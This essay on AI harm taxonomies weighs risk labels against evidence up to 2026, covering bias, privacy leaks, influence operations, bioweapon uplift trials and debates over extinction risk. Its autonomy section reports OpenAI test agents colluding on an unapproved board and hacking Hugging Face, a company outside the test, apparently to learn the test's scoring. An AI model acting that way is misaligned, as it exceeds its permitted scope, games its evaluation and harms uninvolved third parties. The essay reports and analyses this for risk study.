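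METR responded by changing its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The same day, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models lagged where judgement mattered. METR had asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

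How soon the remaining abilities arrive depends on the pace of development, which may have changed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own work, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Staff told them that models mostly assisted researchers and seldom did research alone. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

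Outsiders can't check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Some safety researchers responded to the report by forecasting disaster within a year or less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes those forecasts as contested, and it is too early to judge them. The estimate shows that DeepMind's rule about "several step changes" was fragile, because applying it requires knowing how fast the field is moving, and in late 2026 the best-informed people were still unsure.

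Long horizons are evidence of an ability, but autonomy risk also requires that a system use that ability to do harm nobody asked for. This happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, as it reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

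METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

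OpenAI had asked the agents to hack as part of a test, but it hadn't asked them to hack Hugging Face, a real company with no part in the exercise. Their apparent motive resembles a problem that the Stanford report's safety chapter described in 2021, in which a program earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. METR's account doesn't require the agents to have wanted power or survival, so the incident supports the warnings about badly specified goals much more than those about machines that seek control.

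The Hugging Face incident is enough to move autonomy from a deferred risk to an observed one. It came about five years after DeepMind's team finished its first list, so "several years in the future" was a fair description of the timing.

### Weapons

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

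Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, some general training in using language models, and a description of each goal, but no protocols. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

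The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). There were too few successes to measure the effect precisely. People with models succeeded at 0.79 times the rate of those without, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting people's chances by about three quarters to models more than doubling them.

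Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, but they estimated about an 86 per cent chance of some benefit. They thought the analysis probably ruled out an effect larger than 2.6-fold.

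Language models seemed to help at intermediate stages. People who had them got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. They did best at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but reached it among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

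On another task, assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People using them first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, confidence in the models fell among people who had access to them and rose among people who didn't.

The trial is much better evidence about uplift than a test of a model's knowledge, because it measured what people achieved. Its results also match what OpenAI suspected in 2023, when GPT-4 saved experts hours of reading but gave vaguer answers about procedures with many steps. However, the trial covered only beginners and one kind of biology, and no chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Newer models had also replaced the ones it tested by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

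In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that a later model, Mythos 5 without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The statement about uplift doesn't conflict with the trial's result, because a trained team with money can use an answer that is useless to a student who has never grown a cell. However, Hong and colleagues published their design and counts, while the judgement about the threshold was Anthropic's own.

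None of this evidence involves a weapon that anybody made or used with a model's help, so the risk remains "anticipated" in the 2022 sense. There is now some evidence of uplift, but it is weak for beginners, and for skilled groups it depends mostly on what a developer reports about its own product. DeepMind's only explicit weapons entry, the 2021 one on code for autonomous weapon systems, has had no comparable test.

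### Discrimination and privacy

Most of the risks at the centre of the early lists had already been observed when the lists were written, and discrimination persisted as the models improved. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English and asked for judgements about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death.

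The same models made fairly positive statements when asked about African Americans directly. Anthropic's 2022 study had found that training on human feedback made large models harder to provoke into harmful replies. This training did not remove the prejudice against the dialect, and it could widen the gap between what models said openly and how they judged people. A test for insults would therefore have shown progress while this bias remained.

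The dialect study tested models on hypothetical decisions, so it doesn't show how many people were denied work. As an example of actual decisions, Weidinger and colleagues had cited an older Amazon recruitment program in 2021. Its developers stopped it from marking down applications that contained the word "women", but it remained biased against women because it had learned from the company's past hiring, and Amazon ended the project. The news reports that Rao and colleagues analysed also contain many cases of discrimination, so the label "observed" is justified even without the laboratory results.

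Language models also continued to leak private information. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training text, some of which contained personal details. DeepMind's team had based its 2021 entry on GPT-2, so the problem remained after several generations of models and the safety training that came with them.

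The team's separate entry on correctly guessing private facts was classed as only anticipated in 2021 and 2022. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had models infer characteristics such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at a small fraction of what human investigators would cost. Because this was a demonstration rather than a known harm, the risk remains anticipated under the stricter rule. It should still be taken seriously, because a person doing this to someone else would leave hardly any trace for a journalist or researcher to find.

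### Disinformation, fraud and persuasion

In 2022 DeepMind reclassified disinformation from an anticipated risk to an observed one, without citing a campaign that had used a language model. OpenAI reported five such campaigns in May 2024, in *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, and said it had closed their accounts. The campaigns were based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and had used its models to write comments and articles, among other things. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models.

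In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result of that year's American presidential election, though it warned that there was too little data to be sure. The early lists were right that propagandists would adopt the models, but the expectation of large effects on public opinion remains unproven.

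Experiments suggest that AI could be more persuasive than it has been in actual campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. People in such experiments have agreed to take part and are paying attention, whereas a propagandist has to reach people who are scrolling past. This may explain why the 2024 campaigns achieved so little, though the models had also improved by the time of the experiments.

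Fraud has the clearest record of any malicious use. DeepMind anticipated it in both versions of its taxonomy, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 per cent of the incidents Rao and colleagues had counted by January 2025. Surveillance is harder to judge from their figures because they group it with propaganda.

### Energy, access and work

*Safety Nudges* deliberately excludes unequal access, lost jobs and environmental harm from its categories, because a single conversation is generally not enough to establish them. Researchers have to look for them in electricity bills, prices and employment statistics.

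The International Energy Agency (2025) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total. It expected this to more than double to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI. Alex de Vries-Gao (2025) estimated in the journal *Joule* that AI could already account for up to a fifth of data centres' power demand. Together, these estimates put AI's share of the world's electricity at no more than about 0.3 per cent.

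This supports the concern about growth in "Stochastic Parrots", but suggests that the total is small so far. However, a global average hides the local effects that Bender and colleagues cared about, since a data centre draws its power from one grid and its emissions affect people who may never use the product. AI's share is also estimated from hardware sales and similar evidence, because companies seldom publish how much electricity particular services use.

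In 2022 DeepMind reclassified unequal access from an observed risk to an anticipated one. By 2026 the cost of heavy use made the 2021 label, "observed", look right. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of its coding agents a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own product, but an outside laboratory working the same way would have to, and most universities couldn't afford it.

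In a survey, OpenAI's staff said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, the respondents build the product, and nobody lost a job because of it. The result makes DeepMind's forecast of worse jobs and greater inequality more plausible, but doesn't establish it.

### The revised labels

The table merges some neighbouring entries in DeepMind's lists and adds the two risks the team left out or deferred. "Demonstrated" means researchers have shown the effect in experiments, but evidence of harm outside experiments is missing or too weak.

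| Risk | 2021 | 2022 | Best evidence by late 2026 | Label now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and discrimination | Observed | Observed | Biased judgements of dialect speakers; many reported incidents | Observed |
| Leaking private information | Observed | Observed | More than 10,000 training passages recovered from ChatGPT | Observed |
| Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Anticipated | Accurate guesses from Reddit posts | Anticipated; demonstrated |
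| False or misleading information | Observed | Observed | Wrong materials suggested to novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues; 13% of reported incidents | Observed |
| Disinformation | Anticipated | Observed | Five operations that OpenAI disrupted; no measured effect on an election | Observed |
| Fraud and scams | Anticipated | Anticipated | 15% of reported incidents | Observed |
| Code for cyber attacks | Anticipated | Anticipated | Espionage against about 30 organisations; AISI's 32-step attack finished in 3 and later 6 of 10 attempts | Observed |
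| Code for weapon systems | Anticipated | Dropped from the entry | No comparable test | Anticipated |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Omitted | Omitted | 5.2% against 6.6% in the novice trial; a developer's statement about well-resourced groups | Anticipated; weak evidence of uplift |
| Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Anticipated | Incident counts that also include propaganda | Cannot yet be judged |
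| Overreliance | Anticipated | Anticipated | 2% of reported incidents, together with loss of human agency | Observed, seldom reported |
| Manipulation in conversation | Anticipated | Anticipated | AI that out-persuaded debate champions and canvassers | Anticipated; demonstrated |
| Environmental harm | Observed | Observed | Data centres at about 1.5% of world electricity, with up to a fifth of that due to AI | Observed |
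| Inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Anticipated | OpenAI's survey of its own researchers | Cannot yet be judged |
| Unequal access | Observed | Anticipated | Median use worth $2,400 a day per OpenAI researcher | Observed |
| Autonomy | Deferred | Deferred | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had requested | Observed |

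## Whether the omissions were mistakes

By late 2026 hackers had used a language model against about 30 organisations, and OpenAI's agents had attacked a company without being asked to. The early lists had covered such dangers briefly or left them to other literature. That alone doesn't prove their authors wrong, because a list can be a reasonable guide to the risks of its time and still miss what happens four years later. Some of the authors have also argued that their priorities were right.

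### The case for starting with present harms

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors published an objection three days later through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

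They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But the letter dwelt on "powerful digital minds", and they complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They traced the fear of future machines to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

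Their strongest point was that people who come to see a chatbot as a being with intentions may blame it for damage and forget the company that trained and sold it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products generate. Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

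A related argument had appeared in June 2022, at the same conference as DeepMind's shorter list. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that critics of AI tend to accept its makers' claim that it works. From a repository of over 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure had caused the reported harm. They also described individual victims such as Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy after Michigan's fraud detection software wrongly flagged his claim for unemployment benefit. The state took two years to clear him. The software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 claims in all.

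Raji and colleagues called worries about losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". They argued that the fear of a machine pursuing the wrong goal too well assumes that developers can make it pursue a goal at all. They borrowed Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on exaggerated claims and spreads them. Under this argument, a warning that a product may be dangerously powerful also advertises it.

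The 283 cases show that an AI system can ruin someone's life without being very capable. They don't measure how often AI works, because the team selected cases of failure. As a defense of the early lists, the argument would also exclude risks that those lists included. DeepMind's entries on fraud, disinformation and manipulation all assume a model that works well, and Raji and colleagues said that fears of mass-produced propaganda overlook what language models can't do. A strict rule that risks need evidence before they get attention would have removed the ten anticipated risks from DeepMind's list of twenty-one.

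The defence fits some omissions better than others. DAIR's statement objected to fears about imaginary minds, but a criminal can use a model to write malware whether or not the model has a mind, and a list of harms can include that crime while still blaming the developer for poor safeguards. Even people who worry about distraction may count hacking as a present danger. The UK House of Lords, for example, judged fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, but it included cyber attacks among the near-term security risks.

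In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents were good enough to break into the company's systems, and the measures meant to isolate them failed. The incident therefore can't be classed simply as AI that works or AI that doesn't. Raji and colleagues' classification of failures includes missing safety features, which describes the isolation failure well. A 2021 list could have described autonomy risk in the same way, as an engineering failure for which a company is responsible, without making any claim about digital minds.

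### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

One argument for a narrow scope is that talk of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover, draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this. In one version of the argument, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract people from real harms. Both steps are open to doubt, because the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and more investment doesn't necessarily mean less concern about bias. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

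Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect of existential risk narratives on ordinary people. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second that May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

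Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

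As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
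| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports the distraction claim. Its adjusted P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger third study found a small rise instead. The third study wasn't an exact repeat, because its participants rated every statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the second rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.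 In the third study, people also rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whatever they had read.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments answered after reading five headlines, and they could rate every danger as serious without giving anything up. A laboratory that hires a biosecurity expert may have to do without a specialist in discrimination, and the experiments don't measure choices like that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of treating models as if they were human, makes this distinction. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention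 remains an open question.

The best evidence doesn't support leaving a danger off a list for fear of how readers will react. DeepMind's 2021 report could have covered pathogens in a paragraph, and there is no sign that this would have made readers care less about its entry on stereotypes.

### When waiting is costly

Dan Hendrycks, who had led the 2021 agenda on unsolved safety problems, later made the opposite case with two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Their paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), sorted the dangers by cause into malicious use, competition between developers, accidents inside organisations, and AI that escapes control. They admitted that AI systems weren't yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk in the paper. They still wanted people to ask "what could go wrong?" first, because waiting for more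 advanced systems might mean acting too late.

Whether this is right depends on how much warning a harm gives. Biased hiring software harms people one at a time, so a regulator can act on the early cases, though the first victims suffer badly. An engineered pandemic might give no such warning, and the first solid evidence of the danger could be the disaster itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave the example of COVID-19's omicron variant, which infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery.

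Their claims about the size of the effect are weaker. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and expected AI assistants to increase that number by orders of magnitude. The 2025 trial with novices found no gain on its main measure, and pointed to a gain of only about 1.4-fold on a typical laboratory task. If a project consisted of five independent tasks, five such gains would multiply to about fivefold. As of the summer of 2025, the predicted increase looked wrong for beginners, though better models may change that.

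A list of what could go wrong also has no natural end. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledged that some of their catastrophes were mutually incompatible. Such a list needs a rule for what to leave out, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes one from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and he asked why people shouldn't care about both.

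This table shows how much the rule matters. **Every figure in it is invented for illustration.** The table ranks four risks by the strength of the evidence, from 4 (documented cases) to 1 (argument alone), and then by the yearly chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would seriously harm.

| Risk | Evidence | Chance per year | People harmed | Chance × people | Rank by evidence | Rank by product |
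|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased screening of job applicants | 4 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Leak of private data from a model | 3 | 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2 | 4 |
| Model-written malware shuts hospitals | 2 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Release of a pathogen made with a model's help | 1 | 0.001 | 50,000,000 | 50,000 | 4 | 1 |

The pathogen moves from last place to first, but its new position depends on the assumed chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the chance were below 1 in 2,500, biased screening would come first again, and no experiment could tell those two chances apart. Ranking by evidence avoids such guesses but ignores severity, so the pathogen would stay last even if it threatened everyone alive.

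The product also involves value judgments. It counts both a lost job and a death as one person seriously harmed, and it gives no extra weight to harm that falls repeatedly on the same group, the main concern of fairness research.

A developer could use both rankings. Ranking harms by evidence shows which ones need a remedy now. A risk that ranks high on likelihood times severity but has weak evidence is a good candidate for an experiment, because the result could change the ranking a great deal. In 2021 DeepMind's team came close to this approach when it asked for further analysis of every risk it anticipated, but its list didn't name pathogens or nerve agents, so the request didn't cover them.

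### How many years ahead

No list can cover every future danger, so readers can reasonably expect a taxonomy to cover only a limited number of years. DeepMind's team excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away. The team could not have known the dates below, but the dates show roughly how far ahead it would have had to look.

| Event | Date | After the December 2021 report | After the June 2022 paper |
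|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, some of them in weapons and cybersecurity | August 2022 | 8 months | 2 months |
| Anthropic detects hackers using Claude Code for espionage | September 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | 4 years 7 months | 4 years 1 month |

A general list of harms that calls itself comprehensive should look at least roughly four years ahead, as suggested by how long people use such lists and how long preparation takes. Researchers were still comparing their categories with DeepMind's in 2026. About three and a half years passed between OpenAI's first call for weapons experts and the published results of the novice trial, although different people ran the two. The 2021 version of DeepMind's list could reasonably look less far ahead because it was presented as a starting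 point.

By that measure, the treatment of cyber attack is the hardest to defend. The espionage came within four years of both versions. DeepMind's team had cited the Codex paper, which predicted that stronger models would be more useful to attackers, but still cut the entry on cyber attack to two sentences in 2022.

Leaving autonomy to other literature was more reasonable. The attack on Hugging Face came slightly more than four years after the conference paper, and the team had told readers where to read about autonomy. The team's reason for the omission was weaker than its timing, because the references concerned superintelligence and AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already argued that AI doesn't need to match human abilities to become a source of existential risk. Though not a measurement, that argument was reason enough to tie the exclusion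 to a test, such as whether a model could finish a day's work alone, instead of to distant systems such as AGI.

As far as is known, nobody has yet made or used a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon with a language model's help, so a long entry on these weapons might look excessive even now. But the DeepMind list was at fault for having no entry at all. The team knew Bostrom's article and Kenton's paper, which both mention weapons. One sentence placing weapons outside the list's scope would have kept readers from concluding that the team had considered them and found nothing to worry about.

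"Stochastic Parrots" deserves more leniency for its omissions because it was about the downsides of making models ever larger and didn't offer companies a checklist. The omissions follow from a mistake about what models could do, which many people shared in early 2021.

### The case against two separate fields

Others think the division itself was the mistake. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published a short article in *Science* titled *AI safety on whose terms?* They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a new task force. Lazar and Nelson considered the technical agenda for AI safety inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach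 could limit both the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

Lazar and Nelson argue that the sociotechnical approach was right for catastrophic risks too. The early lists took that approach but mostly covered discrimination and misinformation, while people who worried about catastrophe studied the models themselves. The Hugging Face attack gives Lazar and Nelson some support, because it involved a test that nobody had contained properly, and that failure had as much to do with how an organisation works as with the model's goals.

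The closest thing to a reply from a contributor to DeepMind's list comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who co-wrote both versions. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she criticised the habit of separating existential risks from social ones and cited a page of the 2021 report as an example. She contrasted two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent machine with a bad goal causes a sudden disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

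The steps in the accumulative route come from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a whole affect each other. A local fault, such as a wave of false news, spreads through connected institutions. Faults in different places then amplify each other, and each one reduces the capacity to correct the next. Past some threshold, a small shock is enough to cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrated this with a hypothetical future in which, by 2040, manipulation has ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people can't cooperate because they no longer believe official information, so riots and wars follow.

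Half of the story involves harms central to the early taxonomies, but a cyber attack, which they hardly covered, sets off the collapse. A list of twenty-one separate entries can't represent that connection. The ranking table above has the same fault, because it lists a separate probability and number of victims for each risk.

She answered two objections. The first was that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The example only partly supports her reply, because the world also recovered from the pandemic. The second objection was that nobody could predict such tangled effects. She replied that this is why governments should monitor them, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing their data while a central authority oversees the most advanced systems. She offered no probabilities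 and left it to later work to simulate the process. Her paper explains how the accumulative route could work but does not show that it is likely.

The idea wasn't entirely new. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued that today's social and political harms could magnify other threats to humanity, and described this as a bridge between two areas of study. Their paper appeared a few months after the conference version of DeepMind's paper.

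Kasirzadeh then surveyed published safety research with the computer scientist Balint Gyevnar. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), they searched two large databases up to 1 November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes a system fail. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers about extinction.

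They concluded that AI safety was never mainly about extinction, and that presenting it that way may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist sensible precautions. They also wrote that they didn't mean to diminish existential concerns. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh asked for an agenda that keeps unlikely catastrophes in view while concentrating on risks that are already measurable.

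The count depends on the search, as did the results of the review by Shelby and colleagues. Any paper on AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" could qualify, so research on classifiers that tolerate bad data was bound to appear in large numbers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that their focus on peer-reviewed work left out most preprints, company reports and online forums, where much of the writing on loss of control appears. Their review shows that "safety" has a broader meaning in journals than in the news, but not how much effort goes into each kind of danger.

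Some people want to keep the subjects apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for years, told the journalist Reed Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names (*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, 2024). Albergotti added that a workplace safety agency would do its job badly if it also had to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He feared that political fights over the diversity of generated images would spread to work on bioweapons. Nelson replied that academic and company work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition, and that Britain was the one trying to narrow it.

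Separate names for fields do no harm if someone is responsible for the topics that fall between them. In the Stanford report of 2021, biological weapons fell between the misuse team and the safety team. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes to judge all efforts against AI harms on their merits, whichever field they come from. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether merit means evidence or expected harm.

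### The same complaint about the newer lists

The early lists may have neglected catastrophe, but the newer safety lists may neglect other harms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside include propaganda, surveillance and mass unemployment, yet none of their four categories is about discrimination. None of the eight types in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's deliberately broad review is about discrimination either. The European code of practice names four risks that companies must always assess, and discrimination isn't one of them.

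A paper with a clearly stated scope can reasonably leave out other harms, such as biased hiring in a paper on extreme risks or pathogens in a paper on bias. Omissions are harder to justify in documents that set out what companies have to check. A company could satisfy its published framework by carefully assessing hacking and bioweapons, without ever testing its model for bias against speakers of African American English, though researchers found serious bias of this kind in 2024.

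A partial defence of the newer lists is that ordinary law already forbids discrimination, while few laws deal with a model that helps to make a pathogen. But Raji and colleagues cite Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's argument that American anti-discrimination law would struggle with algorithmic bias, because an automated decision can look statistically valid. They also observe that audits of hiring software mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely whether it predicts well.

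Some critics would reject both sets of priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate over whether AI will lead to utopia or dystopia nor the focus on immediate harms describes the prospects of poorer countries well. Its example is organised misinformation in Kenya, which predates large language models. The lists discussed here come mostly from American and British institutions, which would still decide what belongs on them even if entries on nerve agents or stereotypes were added.

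The complaint is strongest about workers, who were already being harmed. DAIR's statement listed the exploitation of workers first among the ongoing harms and mentioned people who developed post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of generative systems. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's summary treats workers as people whom machines may replace. DeepMind's 2021 report, despite its attention to present harms, excluded the working conditions of data labelers because those harms occur during training.
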